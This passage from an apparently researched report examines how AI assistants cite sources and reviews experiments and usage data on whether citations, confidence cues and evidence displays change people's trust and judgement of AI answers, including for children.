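Many answers contain no links, though estimates of how many vary widely. The analytics company Similarweb estimated that 6.8% of ChatGPT answers had at least one citation in May 2026, up from about 1.3% in June 2025, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Links Out Most On Travel Questions*. The May 2026 figure was 22.6% for travel and 4.8% for education, the lowest of the nine sectors.

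These are commercial estimates. Similarweb sells tools that track how visible companies are in AI answers. Its figures cover only US desktop use, and it doesn't guarantee them. seoClarity, which sells similar tools, got very different results. In its US sample, the share of answers without citations rose from 28% to 48% in March 2026.

The two companies even disagree about the direction of change, most likely because they sampled different questions. Similarweb's rate rose through the spring, while seoClarity saw citations collapse in March and April and recover in May. Similarweb's overall rate covers all kinds of answers, including those where users wouldn't expect a source, such as a rewritten email. seoClarity serves marketers, so its sample probably contains more questions about products, which ChatGPT often searches the web to answer.

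Neither figure is a good guide to how often a child's homework question gets a link. There is better evidence that education questions get fewer links than most, a pattern that also appeared in the 2025 logs of search systems from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. This makes sense if assistants search mainly for information that changes, because the answer to a homework question such as how many hearts an octopus has stays the same.

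A missing citation is therefore a weak signal. It suggests that the assistant didn't search, but it is little evidence of whether the answer is true, since models often get settled school facts right without searching. It also doesn't mean that the model was sure. The signal can also change without warning. In seoClarity's German sample, the share of answers without citations fell from 52% to 41% in March and then jumped to 85% in April, so any rule a user had worked out for interpreting missing links would have become unreliable within weeks. If Similarweb's education figure is even roughly right, students normally see answers with no links, so they have little reason to notice when links are missing.

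### From quoting to composing

An assistant can also make sources clearer by staying closer to their words. Worledge and colleagues tested how much this helps. Their spectrum runs from plain search results, which are entirely passages from web pages, through quoted, paraphrased and entailed answers to abstractive ones, which can include the model's own claims.

For a fair comparison, GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer from a set of source passages and then revised it into the other three kinds. The comparison also included two systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered from its training and a separate tool looked for citations afterwards. The other was Gemini with its double-check feature. The 480 questions included ordinary Google searches, medical questions, questions that required combining several sources, and searches that began with "Explain to a third-grader".

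Thirty-one paid evaluators rated each answer's fluency and usefulness on three-point scales and checked its citation precision and coverage. The study also measured how long evaluators took to decide whether a sentence's citations fully supported it. To adjust for reading speed, it divided each time by that evaluator's average for quoted answers. The table gives some of the results, with coverage calculated from the paper's counts of sentences that failed.

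| Kind of answer | Average length in words | Citations per cited sentence | Citation coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 57 | 1.19 | 90% |
| Paraphrased | 60 | 1.33 | 89% |
| Entailed | 33 | 1.90 | 85% |
| Abstractive | 38 | 1.75 | 76% |
| GPT-4 with citations found afterwards | 34 | 3.14 | 43% |
| Gemini in August and September 2024 | 48 | 1.00 | 17% |

Free rewording made answers more useful. One question was whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer listed facts about the films and directors but left the question unanswered. The entailed answer was a single sentence with a "no" and both nationalities. Evaluators rated plain search results, which averaged 236 words, least useful.

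Paraphrasing a quoted answer barely changed its length or coverage, but it added more than 40% to the time needed to check a sentence. More heavily reworded answers also tended to have more citations per sentence because they combined information from several places, so a long row of links can be a sign that the model did more of the reasoning itself.

Only 3 of the 1,383 citations in quoted answers failed, but all three took the source out of context. In one case, the model quoted a statement about property rights in India as fact, but in the source it was an option in a multiple-choice question. The copied octopus sentence is also taken out of context.

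The questions for third-graders show why quoting alone won't work for children. About one in five quoted answers to these questions had an unsuitable style. One quoted answer, about how the Episcopal Church is organized, used the words "bicameral" and "synodical". The entailed version was much easier to read, but it ended with the claim that church members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". The cited source said only that the church emphasizes shared authority, which doesn't require agreement. Worledge and colleagues present this answer as an example of the benefits of rewording, but by their own definition an entailed answer shouldn't add anything. To catch the addition, a child would have to read the difficult passage that the rewording was meant to simplify.

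GPT-4 and the 2024 version of Gemini are very old, so the coverage figures shouldn't be applied to current products. The 2026 tests of Google's AI Overviews also found claims that the linked pages didn't support, but those tests used different products and measures, so they can't show how much Google has improved.

The difference in checking time probably depends less on the model than on the wording, because readers have to compare even an accurate paraphrase with a source passage that is worded differently. Better tools could shorten the search for the right passage. Anthropic's *Citations*, a feature for developers, returns the exact passages that support each claim. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that links each claim to passages that support or contradict it.

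### Spoken answers

A spoken answer has no citation number to click or site name to glance at, so the assistant has to name the source aloud. There is little public information about how often assistants do this. OpenAI tells users on its help page that they can ask ChatGPT to search the web during a voice conversation, but not whether the voice will name the pages it finds. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT Voice could use more capable models when it needs to search, again without mentioning sources. Google's AI Mode also accepts spoken questions, and Google advises users to check the answers by clicking the links.

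Listeners can't hear quotation marks, so if the octopus answer were read aloud, the sentence copied from OIST would sound like the rest even if the written version had marked it as a quotation. Naming the source for the skin patterns takes extra time: "According to the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology" adds nine words to a 73-word answer. Naming all of the nine or ten sources that ChatGPT typically gave in the 2025 audit could take longer than reading the answer.

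Listeners may also misjudge where an attribution ends. On a screen, a link after the sentence about skin at least suggests that the next sentence needs its own link. In speech, "according to" comes before the claim, so a child could easily assume that the institute also said that octopuses probably dream. To check, the child would have to remember the institute's name, work out how to spell it and find a screen.

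## Experiments on whether citations raise trust

Readers have good reason to trust a claim more after opening the cited page and finding the claim there, but they may also trust it more just because it has a link, without opening the page. Experiments suggest that simply having citations does raise adults' trust, even when the links are wrong, though the effect looks small where researchers have published its size. The main experiments included no children.

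### Relevant and random citations

In March 2024, Ding and colleagues had 303 adults each ask a question-answering website ten questions of their choice. The participants came from Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. GPT-4 generated the answers, the site cut each one to three sentences, and participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned people to see zero, one or five citations per answer. Some of those who saw citations got random ones instead of relevant ones.

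GPT-4 wrote each answer first, and the site then searched Google for the answer's text to find relevant pages. Even the relevant citations were therefore what Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalized, and the study reports no check of whether the pages supported the answers. For random citations, the site showed web addresses from other people's questions, so someone who asked how far away the Moon is might have got a page about mortgages.

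Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. Adding citations raised trust by about 0.4 points, or a sixth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). The number of citations accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in ratings. The type of question had a similar effect, with answers to factual questions scoring about 0.4 points higher than other answers.

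Ding and colleagues' figures only weakly support their conclusion that citations raised trust even when they were random. After they adjusted for age, education and other characteristics, relevant citations added 0.394 points, and making the citations random reduced that gain by 0.268, leaving 0.126. They report no test of whether this remaining gain differs from zero. Judging by the spread of the ratings, its standard error is about 0.11, so it could easily be due to chance.

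Random citations also did worse than relevant ones, which is odd because the two looked identical until someone pointed at the number to see the address. Participants did that for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about a tenth. Ratings for those answers would have had to fall by about 2.7 points to produce an overall drop of 0.268 points. But the answers whose random citations people checked averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all answers with citations.

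The analysis probably makes the difference look more certain than it is. It treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people, although someone who trusts one answer is likely to trust the next. If each person's ratings had a correlation of 0.3, for example, the standard errors would nearly double. The gain from relevant citations would then be barely significant, and the penalty for random ones would not be significant. The study is reasonable evidence that citations raise trust a little, but it can't show how much their relevance matters.

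### Trust as the absence of monitoring

The theory that people check more when they trust less comes from the philosopher Annette Baier, whose work Ding and colleagues read as treating trust as "anti-monitoring". A car owner who trusts a mechanic leaves the car at the garage, while one who doesn't might stay and watch. Checking a chatbot's sources is like watching the mechanic. The researchers expected people to trust an answer more if they could check it, even if they never did.

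They also drew on the idea of social proof, that people look to others when deciding what to believe. On this view, a citation raises trust because it looks like an endorsement from whoever published the page. Both ideas predict this effect, so the rise in ratings can't show which is right.

As the theory predicted, people gave lower ratings to the answers they checked. But participants chose which answers to check, so their doubt may have come before the checking. Someone might look at the source because an answer is surprising, and then give the answer a low rating for the same reason. The paper's summary describes a decrease in trust "when participants checked the citations", which could suggest instead that checking caused the distrust.

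Trust didn't fall after people checked a source, which favors the explanation that doubters check more. The researchers had expected it to fall once someone had seen an irrelevant address, and compared each person's ratings for the three questions before a check with those for the three after it. A check could still have lowered trust in the answer being checked. To find out, researchers would have to require randomly chosen people to look at the source and compare their ratings with everyone else's.

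People were also more likely to check a citation when they saw more of them. Of those who saw five, 58% moved the mouse over at least one, compared with 25% of those who saw only one. They may have been more curious, but a mouse is also more likely to cross a row of five numbers by accident.

People who don't check a source don't always trust the answer. A child who has never used footnotes won't check one, whatever she thinks of the answer, and neither will an adult who doesn't care about the answer. If researchers counted every unopened source as a sign of trust, they would overestimate how much people trust AI answers, probably most for children.

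### Wrong links and less educated users

Li and Aral's large randomized experiment on AI search (2025) gives better evidence on bad citations. *The Rise of AI Search* (Aral, Li and Zuo, 2026) reports that reference links significantly increased trust even when they were incorrect or the model had made them up. It gives the direction of this effect but not its size, so the effect may be as small as the one Ding and colleagues found.

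Links increased trust more among people with less education and among those who worked outside the technology industry. Aral and colleagues conclude that "less educated and less tech savvy consumers" are more vulnerable to errors in AI search. The evidence on education is direct, but the industry someone works in is only a rough guide to how well they understand technology or judge sources.

The experiment by Ding and colleagues doesn't clearly contradict this, although education made no significant difference to their participants' ratings. They tested whether education affected overall trust in the answers, not whether citations affected some people more than others. Only 32 of their participants had no education beyond high school, too few to settle the matter.

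If the education result holds up, links raise trust most among the people who are probably least prepared to judge them. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 Google searches in 2024 and 2025, collecting results from 243 countries. In 2025, Google's AI answers included references 92% of the time, except on Covid, where they did so 50% of the time. Because links are so common, even a small effect on each answer could add up to a lot of misplaced trust.

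### Source icons in a screenshot

A much larger experiment found little effect from showing sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) studied 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least once a month, showing each person one screenshot of a chatbot conversation on a phone. Several of the researchers worked for Meta, which has its own chatbot, when they did the study.

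The chatbot in the screenshot answered a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half of the versions contained a serious error: daily watering for the plant, force multiplied by mass instead of divided by it, or a starting dose five times too high.

Some participants saw source icons under the answer. Others saw a label, a speech bubble or a percentage showing that the chatbot had high or low confidence. Another group saw icons along with wording such as "Plant experts agree", or a warning that few sources gave the same instructions. A control group saw only the answer. After viewing the screenshot for at least 30 seconds, participants rated the answer's accuracy and their trust in the chatbot on five-point scales.

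The type of indicator accounted for only 0.2% to 0.4% of the variation in ratings. People who saw source icons trusted the chatbot more than people who saw a confidence percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw no indicator. The table shows some of the average accuracy ratings.

| Comparison | Higher rating | Lower rating | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer or wrong answer | 3.78 | 3.63 | 0.15 |
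| High confidence or low confidence | 3.77 | 3.62 | 0.15 |
| Source icons alone or confidence bubble | 3.79 | 3.66 | 0.14 |

Among the indicators, source icons were rated highest and the bubble lowest, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two rows are more worrying. People rated wrong answers closer to "mostly accurate" (4) than to "partially accurate" (3). Telling them that the chatbot was confident raised their ratings as much as giving them a correct answer did, although Warren and colleagues had attached high and low confidence to both right and wrong answers.

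The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked about trust again. The indicators no longer made a significant difference, and correctness accounted for 49% of the variation in trust. Warren and colleagues take this as a sign that people ultimately judge AI systems by their accuracy. That may be true when people have just been told whether an answer is correct, but chatbot users normally aren't told, and they might not discover an error until weeks later, if at all.

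Participants also couldn't click on anything in the screenshot, so the experiment measured the impression that source icons make. It can't show what would have happened if people could have opened the pages.

### Links as a sign of research

Interviews help explain why people might trust a link they haven't opened. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them possible designs for displaying sources and confidence. Several took sources as evidence that the AI had gathered information. A 17-year-old said a link made it seem as though "they actually went in and did research."

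Reading a link as a sign of research would have been a mistake for every answer in the experiment by Ding and colleagues, because the website looked for pages only after GPT-4 had written the text. The same 17-year-old still read links this way even though he had followed AI links to fake or nonexistent websites.

Confidence labels can leave a similar impression. One 23-year-old interviewee said that if the AI was very confident, she would know it had double-checked, so she wouldn't need to. Others thought confidence meant the chance that the answer was right, or how closely it followed its source, and several switched between meanings during their interviews.

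The interviewees also disagreed about how many sources an answer needs. One thought a single credible source was enough, another wanted three from different places, and another suggested at least ten. This may partly explain why five citations did no better than one in Ding and colleagues' experiment, though participants there rarely looked at what the sources were.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, found something similar when they watched 20 university students use Microsoft's Copilot to look up the health effects of a cooking ingredient and plan a day out. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy to the students, who didn't feel a need to check the sources. The study was too small to show how common this belief is, and it had no comparison group that saw answers without citations.

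### Why the results differ

Both experiments found tiny effects, so they agree more than their summaries suggest. Citations accounted for about 0.7% of the variation in Ding and colleagues' experiment, and indicators accounted for up to 0.4% in Warren and colleagues' experiment. Ding and colleagues emphasize a significant increase in trust, while Warren and colleagues emphasize how little the indicators mattered.

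The screenshot experiment also split its 5,151 participants among many versions. Judging from its published statistics, only about 520 people saw source icons alone and about 520 saw no indicator. With groups of that size, and after the researchers' correction for comparing several groups, the experiment had roughly an even chance of detecting an effect as large as the one Ding and colleagues found. Its failure to find one is therefore poor evidence that icons do nothing.

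Some of the difference may still be real. Ding and colleagues' participants asked their own questions and could look at a web address. Warren and colleagues' participants read someone else's conversation and had no decision to make, which Warren and colleagues suggest gave them less reason to pay attention to the indicators. People who rated ten answers also had more time to notice the citations than people who rated one.

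In *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, He and Liu (2025) showed each of 394 people one of four source layouts: a collapsible list, previews on hover, a list at the bottom, or a sidebar aligned with the text. The layout had only limited effects on how people perceived the system, and people clicked on the sources infrequently in all four. Because every version had sources, the study can't show whether sources are better than none.

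Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, asked people which response they found more trustworthy, then measured how explanations changed that judgment. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions, and people largely ignored the sources for subjective ones. Ding and colleagues let participants ask anything, so their average may include many questions for which citations make no difference.

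### When more trust is an improvement

A rise in trust is good only if the answers deserve it. Ding and colleagues did not report which answers were right, so the 0.4-point rise they found could mean that people rightly trusted good answers more or that they became more gullible. The increase that Aral and colleagues describe for incorrect links is harder to defend, because the links gave people no good reason to believe the answer.

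A better measure of a provenance cue is whether it widens the gap between people's ratings of right and wrong answers. In the screenshot experiment, that gap was only 0.15 points. If a link raises both ratings by 0.4 points, the gap stays the same and people trust the overdose more along with the correct dose. An ideal cue would raise trust in the correct dose and lower trust in the overdose.

Citations seem to help people tell correct claims from incorrect ones when they show the evidence itself. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) reports two experiments, each with 90 people, on citations that revealed the calculations behind claims about data. These citations tended to make correct claims look more accurate and incorrect claims look less accurate.

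### Adults who already use AI

Most of the people in these experiments were used to AI. Of the 303 adults Ding and colleagues recruited, 257 said they were familiar with ChatGPT. Warren and colleagues turned away anyone who used AI less than once a month. Their interviews included three people aged 16 or 17, all of whom used AI at least weekly.

The effect on younger children could be smaller or larger. Children who don't recognize a source icon have no reason to trust an answer more because of it, while those who share the 17-year-old's belief that links prove research might trust it a great deal more. A single class could include both, and a class average would not show the difference.

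The finding about less educated adults may not apply to children, who differ from these adults in other ways. An adult who left school at 16 may have spent decades learning which newspapers, shops and websites to believe. A nine-year-old has had less schooling and less time to learn this.

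## Experiments on whether sources improve judgement

Some researchers separately record how often people accept right and wrong answers, because trust ratings don't show which answers people act on.

### Counting good and bad acceptances

Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 80 of them right, and a user accepts 70% of the right answers and 70% of the wrong ones. The user then accepts 56 right answers and 14 wrong ones. If adding links raises both rates to 80%, the user accepts 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones. The user now accepts more answers but is no better at telling right ones from wrong ones, because 80% of the accepted answers are right with or without the links.

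If the links instead raised acceptance of right answers to 80% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 60%, the user would accept 64 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and would have started to tell them apart. With a warning that lowered both rates to 60%, the user would accept two fewer wrong answers but also eight fewer right ones.

Counting correct final answers isn't enough to show whether users judge an assistant's answers well. If the assistant is right 80 times out of 100, a user who believes everything it says will be too. Researchers need to report acceptance of right and wrong answers separately, and many don't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of experiments on decisions made with AI, counts 13 studies that measured how often people accepted wrong advice and 8 that measured how often they rejected right advice. A study that measures only the acceptance of wrong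 advice can make a cue look successful when it just makes people suspicious of everything.

### Sources that people have to open

Kim and colleagues first watched 16 people think aloud while using ChatGPT to answer three questions each in June 2024. People ended up agreeing with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and 9 of the 13 where it was wrong. Participants then retried the same questions with suggested follow-ups, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or telling ChatGPT it was wrong. They changed only 3 of 47 answers, but their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

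Checking sources seemed to help more. Across both rounds, people answered correctly 11 times when ChatGPT had given them a wrong answer, and in 7 of those cases they had checked sources. One question asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the number doubled with each square. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong, and one participant believed its answer until they looked at the sources. But in 4 of the 30 cases where people checked sources, they still accepted a wrong answer.

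Nine of the 16 participants thought ChatGPT's responses explained at least partly truthfully how it had reached its answer, two of them because of the citations. The tests of citation faithfulness showed that a citation can't guarantee that such an explanation is true.

In the main experiment, 308 US adults each answered eight questions using a fictional assistant that was wrong half the time. The questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, came from facts in two *Weird But True* books by National Geographic Kids. The assistant's answers came with an explanation (a paragraph of supporting detail), three clickable sources, both or neither. The first two columns of figures in the table come from the experiment. The last two show how many final answers out of 100 would be right if people kept accepting answers at the same rates.

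| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Right final answers if the assistant is right 50% of the time | Right final answers if it is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5 | 58.1 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7 | 66.0 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6 | 65.1 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5 | 68.5 |

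Without explanations or sources, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers. Sources without explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 6 percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. The increase for right answers was not statistically significant on its own, but the difference between the two effects was.

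The best design depends on how often the assistant is right. In the experiment, where half the answers were wrong, sources alone gave the best results. With an assistant that is right 80% of the time, sources and explanations together would do best, and explanations alone would slightly beat sources alone because there are fewer errors to catch. This is only a rough estimate, since people might behave differently with a better assistant.

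Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, while 45 opened at least one every time they could. When the assistant was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who saw sources but didn't open them and 20% when there were no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were.

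The sources in this experiment were also unusually helpful. They were all real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate, so a source attached to a wrong answer could contradict it. In their comments, 45 participants said they had rejected the assistant's answer when it conflicted with the sources. Links outside the experiment may be less helpful. In the 2026 tests of popular Google searches, claims were more than twice as likely to be missing from the cited pages as to be contradicted by them, and a reader who can't find a claim on the cited page may not know whether to reject it.

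When the assistant was wrong, sources made people less likely to accept its answer. They also raised people's overall confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, even though many of those people were still wrong.

### Evidence beside the answer

People seem much more willing to look at evidence when they don't have to leave the page. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 adults to consider an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. For each claim, participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research. They could also click to open two documents that the system had drawn on, without leaving the window. About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any.

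One claim was that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without generating the energy it took to build. The system judged this false, but with only 31% certainty. A reader could see from a few lines in one of the documents that the claim came from a misquotation. The original said that a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less.

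Participants used the system's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. That gap is much wider than any in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, but the tasks were very different. In this experiment, participants who were unsure about a verdict could choose more research instead of committing to the opposite answer, and the researchers hadn't picked claims that people usually get wrong. Every participant also had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap was due to that access.

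The study also cannot show that placement alone made people read the evidence, because the whole task was about checking and participants had little else to do. In early trials, people who only had to decide whether a claim was true often read the documents and ignored the AI, so the researchers changed the question to make them consider its verdict.

Participants said they used the documents in 68% of their decisions. Those who also got a written explanation said they used the explanation about 60% of the time. Explanations made no significant difference to how often people accepted right or wrong verdicts, but they made people less likely to open all the documents (55% to 57% did, compared with 83% of those without an explanation).

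The researchers left out the names of the documents' sources so that familiar names wouldn't sway participants. They told participants to treat the evidence as reasonably reliable, but some still "found it difficult to fully trust" it. Participants tried to guess the source from the layout, the language and especially the use of statistics, and some took numbers as a sign that the source was respectable. Their unease was reasonable, because readers need to know who wrote a passage as well as what it says. Made-up statistics would mislead anyone who treats numbers as a sign of a respectable source.

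*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of how to present evidence, because participants received different kinds at random. Participants checked details that an AI system had supposedly extracted from news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the details were wrong. One group got the full article, another got the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third got an explanation written by a language model.

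People given the three paragraphs judged the answers about as well as people given the full article, and worked faster. The explanations also saved time, but people who read them accepted more answers and missed more errors. The researchers suggest that the full article may be better for complicated answers, which a few paragraphs might not cover.

The researchers told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, which gave its explanations an unfair advantage in persuading people. Sometimes the model explained why the answer was wrong instead. The experiment therefore shows the danger of explanations written to justify an answer. It is still relevant to ordinary assistants, which usually give reasons for their answers whether or not the answers are right.

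Other experiments also found that explanations can mislead. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked claims using search results or a model's explanations. People using explanations were faster and had similar accuracy overall, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Showing both was no better than search results alone. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people rely more on the AI, but much of the increase was on its wrong predictions, so their decisions didn't become more accurate.

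The explanations in the fact-checking experiment may have done less harm because they referred to specific parts of the documents, which participants could open and compare. Several participants said they were helped to spot the AI's mistakes when an explanation didn't match a document. But the researchers didn't test explanations without the documents, so this reason is only plausible.

### Matching every claim with evidence

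More detailed evidence can lower trust without changing what people do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) tested software that splits an AI answer into claims and matches them with claims and evidence in research papers. The software shows which claims have no match and lists relevant points from the papers that the answer left out.

The participants were 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, nearly all with a master's degree or doctorate. Each used PaperTrail for one task and a simpler interface for another. The simpler interface worked more like ordinary citations, showing the original passage when someone clicked a highlighted sentence. In both tasks, participants had to improve an AI draft of about 300 words based on four papers about Mars exploration.

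PaperTrail lowered participants' trust in the AI from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but they didn't edit the drafts more. The researchers scored each final text by its similarity to the draft, with 1 meaning no changes. The average was 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants' confidence in their work didn't change significantly either.

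One reason may be that checking took too long. Participants had about 20 minutes per task, and the system took around 90 seconds to answer a new question. More than half mentioned the lack of time, and one said they relied on the AI more because of it. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use than the simpler interface, and one complained that it was cluttered on a small laptop screen.

The amount of editing is also a poor measure of judgement. Correcting a false number is an important change, but it barely affects the score. The researchers didn't assess the quality of the final texts, so participants may have fixed more errors with PaperTrail without rewriting more. With only 26 people, the study could have missed a modest effect.

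It is also unclear whether the drop in trust was an improvement. In the researchers' tests, PaperTrail extracted 88% of the expected claims from one collection of papers and 62% from another. If it misses a claim in a paper, a sound statement in the answer can look unsupported, and people may trust the AI less because of that error.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also warn people in its own wording, even when there is no source to show. Kim, Liao and colleagues, in *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), gave 404 US adults eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search engine that was wrong half the time. For some of them, half the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but". Others saw a more general phrase, such as "It's not clear, but". Everyone could search the web.

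People who saw no expressions of doubt got 64% of the questions right. First-person doubt raised this to 73%, while the general wording raised it to 68%, which was not a significant improvement. People who had no AI answers got 74% right, so even the best wording only made people about as accurate as they would have been without this unreliable assistant.

The researchers attached the doubts at random to both right and wrong answers, so we can estimate their effect on accuracy in each case. Among people who saw first-person doubts, adding one lowered accuracy from 92% to 89% when the AI was right and raised it from 44% to 52% when the AI was wrong. Among those who saw the general wording, adding a doubt lowered accuracy from 95% to 83% when the AI was right and raised it from 33% to 48% when it was wrong.

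Given these figures, adding doubts at random would be a bad idea for the assistant in the worked example, which is right 80% of the time. If it attached first-person doubts to all 100 answers, people would lose about 2.4 right answers and avoid about 1.7 wrong ones. With the general wording, they would lose about 9 right answers and avoid 3 wrong ones. Doubts are more useful if the assistant can attach them mainly to answers that are likely to be wrong.

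The real harm may be smaller. In a comparison of whole groups instead of individual answers, people who saw doubts did no worse on questions the AI got right. The breakdown into right and wrong answers was also exploratory, so it is weaker evidence than the overall improvement in accuracy.

First-person doubt may have worked better because it sounds like an admission of the AI's limitations. About 21% of people who saw it attributed the doubt to those limitations, compared with 7% of people who saw the general wording. The second group more often thought that the question was hard or that the available information conflicted. People who saw first-person doubt were also less willing to use the system again, so a company might prefer the less effective wording.

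Later results suggest the benefit is hard to reproduce. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested 400 people on logic questions and on estimating quantities from images. They answered alone, then answered again after seeing AI advice that came with a disclaimer, had its uncertainty highlighted, or only implied an answer. These changes reduced acceptance of wrong advice but generally didn't make people better at deciding when to rely on the AI. In some cases, people became more confident after making the wrong choice.

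### Highlighting doubtful passages

Highlighting can show readers which parts of an answer to check. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), a color code for possible errors helped people spot wrong information in AI search answers much more often. Their decisions became more accurate, and most other measures barely changed. This is the best result for highlighting, and later experiments were less successful.

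*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested 192 people on medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, some saw uncertain words shaded in red, and a control group saw no scores. The shading made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them less likely to search the web or check the links, apparently because they relied on the scores instead. None of the designs reliably improved accuracy.

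The shading showed how likely the model had been to choose each word, not how likely a claim was to be true. The researchers wanted to test the uncertainty scores that current methods produce, so they didn't select answers with good scores. Better scores might have helped more.

Shading may also have increased agreement by making the unshaded text look safe. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring individual passages, warns that readers may assume someone has checked unhighlighted text. The method's scores are also least useful for errors a model repeats every time, because the method treats consistency as a sign of certainty. In the octopus answer, highlighting the claim that octopuses probably dream might make the misleading copied sentence after it look verified.

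*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) found that after seeing scores for how factual a response was, people who had missed its errors trusted the model less, while those who had noticed the errors trusted it more. This is weak evidence that the scores improved anyone's judgement. The scores may have corrected people's first impressions, but people who start with unusually high or low ratings often give more moderate ones the next time, whatever they see in between.

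### Readers who can't judge the evidence

Evidence helps people less if they can't understand it. The experiments in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* also compared showing people the steps of an analysis, through citations, with showing them the computer code behind it. When a claim was wrong, people who saw the steps rated it as less accurate than people who saw the code did, probably because the steps were easier to read. There was no clear difference for correct claims.

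People with no independent knowledge of a subject are easy to mislead. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026), researchers secretly replaced a helpful assistant with one that gave wrong answers about videos, and nothing in the answers indicated the change. People who hadn't watched the relevant part got only about 20% of the questions right, yet confidence stayed fairly stable across the experiment.

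Some mistakes are visible in the answer itself. Three of the 12 wrong explanations that Kim and colleagues used contradicted themselves. People accepted these answers 70% of the time, compared with 83% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. Because the contradictions occurred by chance and in only three questions, differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

Spotting the contradictions also took different skills. One explanation gave Brazil's share of South America's population as more than two thirds, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. A reader has to work out that Brazil's share is only about half, which many nine-year-olds couldn't do. Another explanation described the platypus as the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, then named the echidna as a second one, which a child could notice by reading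 to the end of the paragraph.

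## What people do with sources in ordinary use

In experiments, people look at sources partly because a researcher has asked them to judge an answer. In ordinary use, they rarely open the pages that AI answers cite. Yet in surveys, large majorities say they check what AI tells them. Much of this apparent conflict arises because the figures measure different things.

### One visit in a hundred

The best-known records come from Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). In March 2025, 900 US adults let an app record the web pages they visited, which included results for 68,879 different Google searches. Pew ran the same searches again in April to see which ones produced an AI summary, and 18% did. It then looked at what each person did after searching.

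When a page had a summary, people clicked a link inside it in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. They clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary. They also stopped browsing after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same records, counts 91,121 visits to Google results. If 18% of those visits also had a summary, the 1% represents about 160 clicks. That is enough to show that clicks were rare, but too few to show much about who made them. After the researchers adjusted for the length and wording of searches and for differences between people, summaries were still associated with fewer clicks on ordinary results. They don't claim that the summaries caused this, because people may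 want different things from searches that produce summaries than from searches that don't.

The 1% figure is probably too low. Pew collected only the first three links in each summary, so a click on a fourth didn't count as a click on the summary. Some links may also have changed between March and April. Some people may not have seen any links, because a summary on a phone may hide its sources until the reader taps "Show more".

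Google told Search Engine Journal that Pew had used a "flawed methodology and skewed queryset" that didn't represent its search traffic. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, Google also said that it sends billions of clicks to websites every day and had seen no significant drop in total traffic. The criticism of Pew's method has some merit, given the gaps in what it recorded. But total traffic is weak evidence of how often people open the sources behind a summary, because it could stay the same if people clicked less often but searched more.

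### What happens when the summary disappears

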